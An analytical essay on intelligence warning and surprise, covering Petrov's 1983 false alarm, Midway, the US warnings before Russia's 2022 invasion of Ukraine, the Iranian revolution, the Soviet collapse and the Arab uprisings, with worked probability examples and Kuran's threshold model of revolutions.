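On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he did not trust the new system and had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

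Petrov was right to distrust the alarm, even though cry-wolf researchers warn against that reaction. Launching missiles on a false alarm would start a nuclear war that nobody had intended. A leader who waited during a real attack might lose the missiles on land, but those on submarines would survive, and the attack would have happened anyway. The harm from a miss is therefore only the difference that launching early would have made. If a mistaken launch is twice as bad as a miss, then under the alarm rule a leader should launch only if the chance of a real attack is above two-thirds.

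A single warning system can rarely justify that much confidence. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and satellites report missiles in 90 percent of real attacks and on one quiet night in 1,000. A report then raises the chance of an attack to just under 1 percent. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show that few, a report of five missiles puts the chance at about 1 in 5,600.

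The same report might still justify starting the bombers' engines, because the crews can turn them off. But the other side may notice such preparations and mistake them for the start of an attack, so even a step that is easy to reverse can be dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

### What can be done about it

Stating a probability is the remedy with the best evidence. When LeClerc and Joslyn added the chance of freezing to the forecast, students followed the advice more and made better decisions. This helped more than reducing false alarms did. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, the stated probability affected what people paid much more than their history of false alarms did. A mild night also doesn't prove a forecaster wrong if the forecast gave a 30 percent chance of frost.

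Intelligence officers would find this harder than forecasters do, because they warn of war too rarely to build up a long record against which to check their probabilities. Grounds also notes in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* that it was unclear whether everyone could use probabilities equally well.

Simply raising the warning threshold is less promising. Simmons and Sutter found that longer notice and fewer false alarms had about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that the weather service could not save lives by moving the threshold in either direction. By 2017 American forecasters had nevertheless become stricter about issuing warnings. Their skill had not changed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, so they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes.

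Graded alerts let a government respond to weak evidence without mobilising fully. The evidence for them is indirect. People in the British experiment could choose any amount between 0 and 500 points, and those who had been through many false alarms offered about 8 percent less. A yes-or-no choice might have led some of them to do nothing. But the grades have to suit the danger. Short had three alert levels in Hawaii in 1941. The first was for sabotage, the second added defences against air attack, and the third was for invasion. He chose the first, which saved effort, but he also had his aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard, and this made them easier to bomb.

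Small, reversible precautions have a better record. After King Hussein's warning in September 1973, Dayan still thought war unlikely but sent tanks from another armoured brigade to the Golan Heights. Brookings credits this with saving Israel's position there when Syria attacked. Elazar's alert of 5 October shows the limits of such precautions, because he and Dayan had overestimated how long the regular army could hold out without the reserves.

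The last remedy is to explain afterwards why an alarm was false. The American weather service has no regular way of telling people that a tornado warning proved false, or why. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and a few thought that forecasters were lying. An explanation might move some people from the second view to the first, but it might not change what they do, since their definitions did not predict whether they took shelter.

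Another reason for an intelligence service to review its false alarms is that the enemy may only have postponed the attack. Israeli analysts conducting such a review in the summer of 1973 would have had to explain why Egypt's bridging equipment was still beside the canal.

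## Warnings that worked, from Midway to Ukraine

Most research on warning starts from disasters, but disasters alone cannot show what causes them, because the same conditions may also precede successful warnings. Suppose that rivalry between intelligence agencies preceded nine out of ten famous surprises. If it also preceded nine out of ten attacks that governments saw coming, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't help explain the surprises. If it preceded only three out of ten of those, it probably matters. Ikani notes that researchers seldom examine successes, which are less visible and often stay secret. A warning that stops an attack also usually looks like a false alarm.

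The best-known success, the warning before the Battle of Midway, involved many of the problems that historians blame for the surprise at Pearl Harbor, including fragmentary evidence and a quarrel between analysts in Hawaii and Washington.

### Midway

After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Joseph Rochefort's codebreaking unit in Hawaii began work on JN-25, the main Japanese naval code. Rochefort felt personally responsible for having missed the attack, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. By spring 1942 the unit could still read only a small part of what it intercepted. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) recounts that this was enough for daily assessments of where Japanese forces were and what they intended. The assessments pointed to a large operation in the central Pacific and the Aleutian Islands.

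The Japanese messages called the main target "AF". When the analysts reconstructed the grid from Japanese maps of the Pacific, AF fell on Midway, a small American base more than a thousand miles northwest of Hawaii. A rival team of codebreakers in Washington was not convinced.

Rochefort's unit therefore set a trap. The Navy used an undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, to order the base at Midway to report by unencrypted radio that its freshwater plant had broken down. Soon afterwards the Americans decrypted a Japanese message that AF was short of fresh water.

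This was much stronger evidence than an ordinary intercept, because the Americans had designed it so that only one explanation would fit. Suppose they had put the chance that AF was Midway at 70 percent. If it was, there was perhaps a 60 percent chance that the Japanese would hear the report and repeat it in a message the Americans could read. If AF was somewhere else, the chance of a message about its water supply was 1 percent at most. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 60, so receiving the message would raise the probability from 70 percent to over 99. If no message had come, the probability would have fallen only to about 49 percent, since the Japanese might not have been listening.

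The trick identified only the place. Rochefort's analysts worked out the date by breaking the Japanese date cipher, and Washington disputed that answer too. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel as commander of the Pacific Fleet, had to choose between the two teams.

Safford (2020), in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, reports the argument for trusting Hawaii. If the fleet got ready for an attack on 3 June and none came, the Navy "may look silly", but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If it did not get ready and the Japanese came, it would be Pearl Harbor all over again. This is the alarm rule in everyday words, with the cost of each error stated. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no such weighing in the papers of 1941. (Safford, whose account appeared long after his death, was not a neutral witness. One of Rochefort's opponents had taken over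 his job as head of naval codebreaking early in 1942.)

Nimitz sided with Rochefort. He recalled two carriers from the South Pacific, which refuelled at Pearl Harbor and sailed on 28 May. Workers finished repairing a third, the *Yorktown*, on 30 May, and it joined the other two at sea on 2 June. The services also flew more aircraft to Midway than its airfield could properly hold. On 4 June American planes fatally damaged four Japanese carriers, and the United States lost the *Yorktown*. The warning put the American carriers in the right place, but the United States could still have lost the battle, since the first waves of American planes did little damage and suffered heavy losses.

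*Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) credits Rochefort with persuading Nimitz to trust the analysis. This success helped Rochefort little in Washington, and the Navy removed him from his post in the autumn of 1942.

### Comparing successes with failures

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared Midway with Pearl Harbor in his 2013 book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. He then tested his explanation on other military surprises and on terrorism. For terrorism, he compared the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and the attacks of 11 September with a 1993 plot to bomb landmarks in New York. The FBI had an informant among the plotters and arrested them while they were mixing explosives.

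According to a review from the US Air Force's Air University, Dahl concluded that governments prevent surprise attacks when they have precise tactical warning and decision-makers receptive to it. General warnings rarely lead to action. In a 2011 article, he had examined 176 plots against American targets that failed over 25 years and found that informants, undercover officers and tips from the public were especially useful in stopping them.

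Dahl's finding seems to contradict Grabo, who thought that strategic warning made tactical warning usable. But the war had already given Nimitz strategic warning before Midway, as Betts objected when Levite compared that battle with Pearl Harbor. Intelligence had also improved and the commander had changed since December 1941, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Reviewers also describe Dahl's finding differently. One lists a lack of tactical intelligence among the causes of Pearl Harbor. Another Air University reviewer writes that officers had information, analysed it and presented it in both cases, and that the main difference was in the commanders.

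The foiled plots have a different problem. Police can arrest only people they have identified, so they had precise information about nearly every plot they are known to have stopped. If a guard at the door made a terrorist give up, nobody may ever have recorded the plot. General precautions could therefore prevent more attacks than Dahl's method can detect.

Leaders who are receptive to a warning also need a useful way to act on it. Air University's reviewer complains that Dahl does not explain what U.S. leaders could have done to prevent the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, even if they had been more willing to consider the intelligence.

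*Intelligence success and failure* (Bar-Joseph and McDermott, 2017) compares two episodes involving the same country in each of three wars. Stalin refused to believe that Germany would invade in June 1941, but that autumn he accepted reports that Japan would not attack in the east, and brought troops from Siberia to defend Moscow. Israel was surprised on 6 October 1973, but within a week it learned from a Mossad source that Egyptian armour was about to advance further into Sinai, so its forces waited for the attack and defeated it. In Korea, the Americans did not foresee the North Korean invasion of June 1950, and then misjudged China's intervention a few months later.

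McDermott said in the Watson Institute's *By deconstructing past military outcomes, Rose McDermott's book offers prescriptions* (2017) that "no one had ever dealt with successes", which is unfair to Dahl. But the book's design improves on Dahl's in one way, because each pair of cases involves one country, so differences between national cultures and institutions cannot explain the results. Bar-Joseph and McDermott attribute the results mainly to the individuals in charge and whether they learned from the first shock.

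These successes are hard to interpret because they always come after the enemy has already attacked. By then another attack is easy to imagine, and the army has mobilised, so responding takes much less effort. Even someone who had learned nothing would be readier to act. The leaders' fixed personalities can't explain the change either, because the same men were often in charge. Stalin misjudged the threat in June but judged correctly in the autumn, and Zeira still headed Israeli military intelligence when Egypt attacked again on 14 October. Korea is better evidence for the human explanation, since MacArthur discounted the Chinese threat when he was already at war. But China was a new enemy, and a single case is limited evidence.

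### What Washington and London saw

The Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a better test, because the governments that predicted it were at peace with Russia and had good reason to hope for a diplomatic settlement. The fullest account is *Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a study for the US Army War College. It relies heavily on what American officials told journalists afterwards, so it probably presents them somewhat too favourably.

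In April 2021 American intelligence noticed unusually large numbers of Russian troops near Ukraine. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, thought President Vladimir Putin was considering military action, perhaps a limited incursion. President Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva in June, and the White House believed the crisis had passed. In July Putin published a long essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians belonged to one nation.

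In September Russia held a large exercise, Zapad, with Belarus. It could have been routine or, like Egypt's in 1973, a cover for an attack. American defence analysts looked for differences and found that the exercise was larger than the previous year's and used a different mix of forces. Some important units then stayed in Belarus with their ammunition when they should have gone home.

By mid-October Biden's advisers could use intercepts, human sources and satellite photographs to brief him on Russia's plan. Under the plan, Russia would attack on several fronts in winter, when tanks can cross the frozen ground more easily. Two forces would take Kyiv from the north within days, while Russian military intelligence eliminated the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and installed a friendly government. British intelligence agreed that an invasion was likely.

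Some American officials still thought Putin was bluffing. The troop build-up could not settle the question, because Russia would also need troops for a bluff. But a bluff works only if the other side sees it, so preparations that Russia tried to hide were much better evidence of an invasion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst gave an invasion a 30 percent chance and a bluff 70 percent. If a visible build-up was 95 percent likely before an invasion and 90 percent likely in a bluff, seeing one would raise the chance of an invasion only to 31 percent. If secret work on a replacement government was 60 percent likely before an invasion and 5 percent likely in a bluff, discovering it would raise the chance to 84 percent.

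The Biden administration began preparing before it was certain that Russia would invade. A team from several agencies planned for a Russian show of force, a limited incursion, all-out war and an occupation of most of Ukraine. In early November Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to tell Putin what the Americans had seen and what consequences he would face if he invaded. Burns came home believing that Putin had decided to attack, although in December the White House still said that he had not made a final decision.

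### Making the warning public

Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 with masked soldiers it would not acknowledge, and several of Biden's officials had been in government at the time. They expected Moscow to invent an excuse again and wanted to expose it first. A team of officials chose the secrets they wanted to use, and the intelligence agencies decided which ones they could release without revealing their sources.

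The first disclosure went to *The Washington Post*, which reported on 3 December that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January the administration said that Russia had sent operatives to eastern Ukraine to stage an attack on its own side, and was recruiting Ukrainian officials to run an occupation government. Later that month the administration revealed that Russia was moving blood supplies and building field hospitals. On 3 February it described a Russian plan to film a fake massacre, with actors playing mourners.

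These disclosures did not prevent the invasion. They may have made Russian excuses less believable, and people outside government could check some of the disclosures against commercial satellite photographs. But as Jones points out, an adversary learns something from each release about whom the Americans are watching.

The Americans were less accurate about the date. Officials had at first thought 20 January likely, and on 10 February intelligence agencies told the White House to expect an attack around the 16th or 17th, a week too early. That error is small after four months of notice. Putin may also have delayed the attack, but nobody outside his circle can say whether the publicity was a reason.

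### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it

At a summit in Rome at the end of October, Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. Two weeks later Haines briefed the ambassadors of all thirty NATO members. Those from Britain, Canada and the Baltic states accepted her evidence, while French and German officials objected that Russia had too few troops in place to occupy Ukraine. Some NATO intelligence chiefs "dismissed the idea of an invasion out of hand", according to Shaun Walker's February 2026 reconstruction for *The Guardian*, which Jones quotes.

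French intelligence saw the Russian build-up clearly. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defence staff, said after the invasion that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. They were right about the expense but wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation.

Many Europeans also remembered Iraq. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and Washington added that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles. An important part of the case came from a single defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying to the German officers who questioned him. Because Iraq had hidden weapons before, analysts treated a lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding them again. A French insider quoted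 by Ikani said people in Paris considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". The Americans had also failed to foresee how quickly Kabul would fall to the Taliban in August 2021.

Distrust of this kind matters most when the evidence is secret. Suppose a French analyst also started at 30 percent, but thought there was an even chance that the report about a replacement government was mistaken or slanted, and that a mistaken or slanted report like this would turn up half the time whatever Russia was planning. The report would then raise the analyst's estimate of the chance of an invasion to 46 percent, compared with the American's 84. Washington could have narrowed the gap by showing its allies how it got the information, but it seldom shares raw intelligence for fear of losing the source.

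The faulty intelligence on Iraq probably explains less of France's doubt about the American warnings over Ukraine than people say. Few of the senior French officials of 2022 had held senior posts in 2003, and in the years between, France had often relied on American and British intelligence against terrorism. Canada had also refused to join the invasion of Iraq, but it believed the warning about Ukraine from Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence.

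Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, told a parliamentary committee on 16 February that Russia was ready to attack at any time but that the order had not been given. Its head, Bruno Kahl, later said the service had been confident two weeks beforehand that a large invasion was coming, and that people had dismissed its warnings as fearmongering. The vice chancellor, Robert Habeck, said the warnings had come late. Kahl arrived in Kyiv for talks on the evening of 23 February and had to leave on a 40-hour drive after the invasion began.

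Analysts could see the danger without secret sources. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) examined what selected researchers at German universities and think tanks published between 1 November 2021 and the eve of the invasion. She found a steady flow of timely, accurate and convincing warnings. Experts she interviewed said the government had shown little interest in discussing a large invasion, and one official admitted doubting the American and British disclosures because their sources were unknown. Because Michaels selected the researchers, her study shows that good warnings were available, but not that most experts gave them. Other researchers have argued that most think-tank analysts and academics failed to anticipate the invasion, though these studies looked at work in English.

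Kyiv held back partly because acting on the warnings carried its own risks. Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned Zelensky in person on 2 November. On 12 January Burns told him that Russia meant to seize Hostomel airport, near the capital, and fly in troops. Zelensky complained that the early warnings lacked detail and that Washington would not say enough about its sources. He also asked why Washington had not sent better weapons sooner if the danger was so urgent. He feared that a public alarm would cause panic and wreck the economy, and that full mobilisation would let Putin claim that Ukraine was preparing to attack.

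Zelensky's own military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, had said publicly in November that Russia would attack in January or February. But Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the east and thought the force north of Kyiv was a diversion. When Russia invaded, its troops outnumbered the defenders there by about twelve to one. Fear of panic is a reasonable excuse for Zelensky's calm speeches, but a weaker one for leaving the approaches to the capital so thinly defended, since the army could have moved some troops there without announcing a general mobilisation.

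### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

The services that predicted the invasion badly misjudged what would follow. American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. General Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment". Critics argue that a more accurate assessment would have led to earlier and larger deliveries of weapons.

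Overrating the Russian army may have made it easier to predict the invasion. Putin also expected a quick victory, so an analyst who shared that view would have found an invasion sensible, while one who foresaw heavy Russian losses might have thought it absurd. The French judged the war more accurately than the Americans did, but were less accurate about Putin. The Americans did not depend on such reasoning because they had evidence of the plan. A service without that evidence would have needed to estimate Russia's likely losses and, separately, the losses Putin expected.

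### Grading a warning

A single verdict of success or failure hides these differences. Ikani separately grades whether the analysis was accurate and in time, whether the warning reached the people who could act, and whether they took it seriously. Each grade can be a full success, a near success, a moderate result, a significant failure or a complete failure.

Her account of Russian interference in the 2016 American election shows why it helps to separate the analysis behind a warning from its delivery. In 2015, American intelligence correctly identified Russian hackers in the Democratic National Committee's computers. When an FBI agent called to warn the committee, the switchboard put him through to the help desk. The committee fully cooperated only after another nine months of calls.

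In the table, the first three rows give Ikani's own grades. The others apply her definitions to Midway and Ukraine.

| | Analysis | Delivery | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, election of 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| European Union, Crimea in 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |
| Britain, COVID-19 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
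| US Navy, Midway | Near success | Near success | Full success |
| United States, Ukraine in 2022 | Near success | Full success | Full success |
| Germany, Ukraine in 2022 | Moderate | Moderate | Significant failure |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Moderate | Near success | Moderate |

Ikani counts the American warning of 2022 as a success even though it did not stop the war. The grade for analysis is lower because analysts got the dates wrong and misjudged how Ukraine would fight. Germany's grades are the least certain because Kahl and Habeck disagree about what its intelligence service said and when.

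Reception is the hardest column to grade. Ikani accepts that leaders who reject a warning have not failed if they reject it on its substance. Zelensky has a fair claim to have weighed the risks, but the officials in Berlin who did not want to discuss an invasion have a poor one. Grading also becomes circular if an analyst calls leaders receptive only because they acted, then uses their receptiveness to explain why they acted.

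At Midway and in Ukraine, the analysts knew something about the enemy's actual plans. The leaders they advised also had a recent missed warning in mind, since Nimitz's fleet had been surprised at Pearl Harbor and Biden's officials had been surprised over Crimea. The French and Germans were thinking of a false alarm, which would naturally make them ask for more evidence.

The potential harm from a false alarm may have mattered as much as either. Nimitz could send his carriers back to their stations if no attack came, and Washington risked mainly embarrassment. But a false alarm could have severely damaged the Ukrainian economy, and Germany had a gas pipeline and years of diplomacy with Russia to lose. Leaders who seem closed-minded may just have more to lose if a warning is wrong. NATO eventually got around this problem when, after a month of briefings, the allies agreed to differ on whether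 Russia would invade and to start planning in case it did.

Knowing the enemy's plan is not enough. Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan, which it code-named Jericho Wall, and was still surprised on October 7, 2023. Once the Americans had Russia's plan to invade Ukraine, they kept checking whether Russia was preparing to carry it out, and found that it was deploying field hospitals and blood supplies.

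## Surprise without an attacker: Iran and the Soviet collapse

By October 2021 American officials had Russia's plan for invading Ukraine and could check whether Russia was carrying it out. Nobody had written a plan for the fall of the Shah of Iran or the end of the Soviet Union, so spies had none to steal. Both were mysteries rather than secrets, and most of the people who brought these governments down did not know beforehand that they would.

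Even perfect access to the leaders would have helped only a little. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall fell, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, did not discuss Germany, according to The New York Review of Books. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told it about preparations for secession in the Baltic republics and added, "I smell an overall collapse." An American reading the minutes would have learned a good deal about the mood in Moscow, but would have found no information about the Wall.

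### Iran: a belief that only the revolution could disprove

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran collected what well-informed people had expected in Iran. A CIA study found the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. Moscow supported him until the last few weeks. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the opposition, predicted victory in public, but in spring 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. In December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. The Shah left Iran in January 1979, and Khomeini returned to Tehran two weeks later.

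In August 1978 CIA analysts wrote that "Iran is not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary state". Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, cites this line as an example of a real intelligence failure. Robert Jervis, a scholar of misperception, investigated the failure for the CIA soon afterwards and later published the study in *Why Intelligence Fails*. He found that the agency had very few people working on Iranian politics and that these analysts underrated religion as a political force.

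He also found a flaw in their reasoning about the Shah. They thought the Shah was strong and would use all his force if the protests seriously threatened him, so as long as he held back, they concluded that he was not in serious danger. Hardly anything could have disproved this belief in time, because the one clear refutation would be the Shah falling without ever having used his full strength.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that the Shah is in mortal danger at 20 percent. He thinks a Shah in mortal danger would crack down hard within a month 90 percent of the time, and a secure one 10 percent of the time. After a month without a crackdown, he should lower the chance of mortal danger to about 3 percent. If he instead thinks a Shah in mortal danger might well hesitate, and would crack down only 45 percent of the time, the same month without a crackdown lowers the chance only to 13 percent.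 Stalin had made a similar mistake when he was reassured by each day that passed without a German ultimatum.

The belief had some basis, since the Shah had crushed an uprising in 1963. In September 1978 he declared martial law, and soldiers killed protesters in Tehran, but he kept mixing force with concessions. He also had cancer, which he hid from the Americans and which may have made him less decisive. His illness was an ordinary secret that a good source could have revealed. Analysts could also have written down how an indecisive Shah would behave and compared that with what he was doing.

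### How one person can start a revolution

Kuran argues that such surprises happen because people who dislike a government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, people choose which side to take in public based on how others will treat them and how uncomfortable it is to say something they don't believe. The treatment they can expect improves as more people openly join their side. They ignore the effect of their choice on the country, because one more supporter hardly changes the outcome.

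A simple version of the model shows how these combine. Let S be the share of people who openly oppose the government, and let x be a person's private opinion, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly against it). If both considerations count equally, joining the opposition is worth S + x to him and staying with the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). He joins when

S > 1 − x

A person with a private opinion of 0.8 will therefore join once open opposition passes 20 percent, which is his threshold. If the government punishes opponents with a penalty worth c, his threshold rises by c/2, although his opinion has not changed.

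Kuran's best-known illustration, from his 1991 article on Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never*, is a society of ten people. The first row of the table gives each person's threshold, the level of opposition at which he is willing to join. The second row shows the same society after one person has become slightly braver. The last two rows show further variations.

| Thresholds (percent) | Average | Final number of protesters |
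|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |
| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 60, 100 | 30 | 1 |

In the first society, one person protests regardless of what the others do, which puts open opposition at 10 percent. Everyone else will join only once it reaches at least 20 percent, so he remains alone. In the second society, the next person needs only 10 percent and joins him. Opposition is now 20 percent, which is enough to bring in the third person, then the fourth, and so on until nine people are protesting and only the tenth stays loyal.

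The third society has the same brave second person, but the protest stops at two because the third person is slightly more cautious. An analyst who measured everybody's threshold to within ten points could not tell these three societies apart. Measuring average discontent would not help either, because the fourth society is by far the most discontented and has one protester. A second protester there would bring out seven more people.

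After a revolution, nine people have openly turned against the government, and historians can ask them why. They had the same grievances the day before, when eight of them were keeping quiet. People who had been fairly content now also have a reason to claim they always hated the old regime. So a revolution can be easy to explain afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it.

The model's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome, because thresholds are visible only after people act. Researchers have tested it on simulated populations, as in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019). Such experiments can show that the mechanism produces rare, sudden cascades, but not that it moved people in Tehran.

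It does give analysts a reason to watch how severely a government punishes dissent, because a change in severity shifts everyone's threshold at once. If all the positive thresholds in the first society fell by ten points, all ten people would end up protesting. Mikhail Gorbachev openly caused a similar shift in 1989 when he made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the communist governments of Eastern Europe.

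### Decline, crisis and dissolution

Berkowitz divides warning about the Soviet Union into three tasks. Analysts had to notice the economic decline five to ten years ahead, see a political crisis coming one to five years ahead, and recognise in the last year that collapse was near.

The CIA noticed the Soviet economic slowdown early. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) recounts that in January 1964 the agency put annual growth over the previous two years at under 2.5 percent, compared with 6 to 10 percent in the 1950s. Bad harvests explained much of the drop, and growth partly recovered, but the CIA's estimates kept falling from the late 1960s onwards. In 1977 its analysts wrote that the Soviet formula for growth, using ever more labour and capital, would no longer work. *Gorbachev's Economic Programs* (CIA, 1988), a joint assessment by the American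 intelligence agencies, predicted no substantial improvement over the next five years.

The agencies were less successful at predicting the political crisis. In November 1985, eight months after Gorbachev took power, they judged that the country's troubles would not challenge the system of political control during the next five years "and for the foreseeable future". Berkowitz observes that the collapse came just after those five years ended. This is generous to the agencies, because the Communist Party lost its constitutional monopoly of power in March 1990, well within the five-year period.

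By spring 1989 CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union was less stable than at any time since Stalin's purges of the 1930s (*Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev*, 1989). Berkowitz quotes this paper as if it were a joint estimate, and says the agencies were by then describing the situation as essentially irretrievable.

The actual joint estimate of November 1989, which the CIA later declassified, was much calmer. The agencies accepted that the crisis could threaten the system's viability, but most analysts expected Gorbachev to manage it for the next two years without massive repression. They thought concessions and warnings would probably weaken the Baltic republics' drive to secede. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence dissented because he saw a significant chance that Gorbachev would progressively lose control. Lithuania declared independence less than four months after the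 estimate.

In November 1990 the agencies admitted that they had overstated Moscow's ability to contain the republics, and this time they forecast only one year ahead. They saw a nearly even chance that the situation would deteriorate further but the system would hold together. They gave anarchy, military intervention and the beginnings of a recovery each a chance of 1 in 5 or less, and thought a coup was the least likely form of military intervention.

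By 10 April 1991 the White House was worried enough that its staff requested a closely held CIA study of who might replace Gorbachev and what might trigger the change (Gompert, 1991, *The Gorbachev Succession*). On 25 April the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis sent the White House a separate memo, "The Soviet Cauldron". Its analysts wrote that the planned economy had broken down beyond repair and that "explosive events" had become increasingly possible. They listed riots, mass strikes, the death of a leader, a botched use of force, and a move by reactionaries who thought their last chance had come.

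They considered an organised attempt to restore dictatorship the most fateful of these, and believed military and security chiefs were already preparing for one. They expected the plotters to start in Moscow by arresting Boris Yeltsin, who led the Russian republic, and to set up a committee to save the fatherland. But they doubted the coup would work, because the plotters would have too few reliable troops and their opponents would probably refuse to give in.

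This was a good description of the coup attempted that August, except that the plotters failed to arrest Yeltsin. The plotters gave up within three days. The analysts were less accurate about what would follow. They thought the most likely result by the end of the decade, "if not earlier", was a few independent states alongside a confederation that included Russia. In June the agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union "in its present form" would not exist in five years. It lasted six more months, and no real confederation replaced it.

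The CIA also gave a last-minute warning of the coup. Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty transferring power to the republics on 20 August. On 17 August President George H. W. Bush read in his daily intelligence briefing that hardliners might act before the signing, and they struck the next day. Robert Gates, who handed him the briefing, regarded this as a warning, but Bush recalled that it contained no specific information on what might happen or when.

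The detail Bush wanted was a secret that a source among the coup's planners could have revealed. No source could have told him that the coup's failure would lead to the end of the Soviet Union by Christmas. In March 1991, about 70 percent of voters in Ukraine supported keeping a reformed union, but in December more than 90 percent voted for independence. The March question was vague, but both ballots were secret, so the hidden preferences Kuran describes cannot easily explain the whole change, and many people probably changed their minds.

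### Did the CIA miss it?

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the CIA had failed so badly that it should close. In *Do We Still Need the C.I.A.?* (1991), he wrote that it had been "repeatedly wrong about the major political and economic questions" for a quarter of a century. He accused it of overstating the size of the Soviet economy about threefold and of reporting that it was growing faster than the American one.

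The charge about growth fits the late 1950s, when the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, warned that Soviet industry was growing by 8 or 9 percent a year, but not the following decades. Moynihan's favourite evidence was Stansfield Turner's statement that he had never heard CIA analysts suggest that numerous Soviets recognised a systemic economic problem. But Turner, who ran the agency from 1977 to 1981, had himself given Congress a bleak account of the Soviet economy every year from 1977 to 1980. MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* reprints excerpts from this testimony. MacEachin headed the Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989 and was defending his own record, but anyone could have read the testimony at the time.

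The size of the economy is harder to judge. Trachtenberg thinks the CIA's figures were probably too high but finds little evidence for a threefold error. The agency put growth in the early 1980s at nearly 2 percent a year, while Berkowitz says it was essentially zero. An error of two percentage points a year would take about 55 years to make an economy look three times too big, so most of a threefold error would have to come from how analysts converted Soviet output into dollars.

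MacEachin concedes that CIA analysts almost certainly failed to allow fully for the poor quality of Soviet goods. In 1987 one CIA reference book even put output per head slightly higher in East Germany than in West Germany, because two analysts had used different conversion methods. Another CIA handbook put West Germany 32 percent ahead for the same year.

MacEachin asks whether it would have mattered if the CIA had estimated that Soviet output peaked at 40 percent of America's rather than nearly 60 percent. It might have. In 1988 US intelligence agencies thought the military consumed 15 to 17 percent of Soviet output. If they were right about military spending but the economy was a third smaller than they believed, the military's share was about 24 percent. That would leave the government much less to spend on keeping consumers content. The CIA could be right that the economy was slowing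 and still underestimate how fragile the country was.

MacEachin also accepts that the CIA did not forecast the break-up "either in timing or form". He argues that the break-up depended largely on accidents, such as the death of Gorbachev's predecessor in 1985 and the choice of Gorbachev over a rival who might have changed little. This is a good defence for the early 1980s but a poor one for the joint estimate of November 1989, when Gorbachev had been in charge for more than four years and the Baltic independence movements were marching.

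Better warning might not have changed American policy much. Bush had decided to stay with Gorbachev because he feared that switching to Yeltsin would provoke a worse crackdown. Berkowitz and Richelson's *The CIA Vindicated* cites a May 1991 CIA assessment that power would shift to the republics within a year unless a coup prevented it. The assessment was accurate and came early enough for Bush to act on it, if he had wanted a different policy.

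### Warning of weakness without a date

The Arab uprisings also tested whether analysts can warn that a government is weak without being able to say when it will fall. On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. President Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011, and Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, resigned on 11 February. By the end of the year rebels had killed Libya's ruler, and Yemen's president had agreed to step down.

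Nobody could have predicted that Bouazizi's protest would start a revolution. Another Tunisian vendor had set himself on fire in March 2010, and no revolution followed. *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) notes that identical triggers can have different results.

But it was well known that Egypt and Tunisia had ageing rulers, rigged elections and many unemployed graduates. Stephanie O'Sullivan, then a nominee for a senior American intelligence post, told the Senate in February 2011 that the agencies had warned of instability in late 2010 without knowing what would trigger it. The warning evidently had little influence, because on 25 January, as crowds filled central Cairo, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the American assessment was that Egypt's government was stable.

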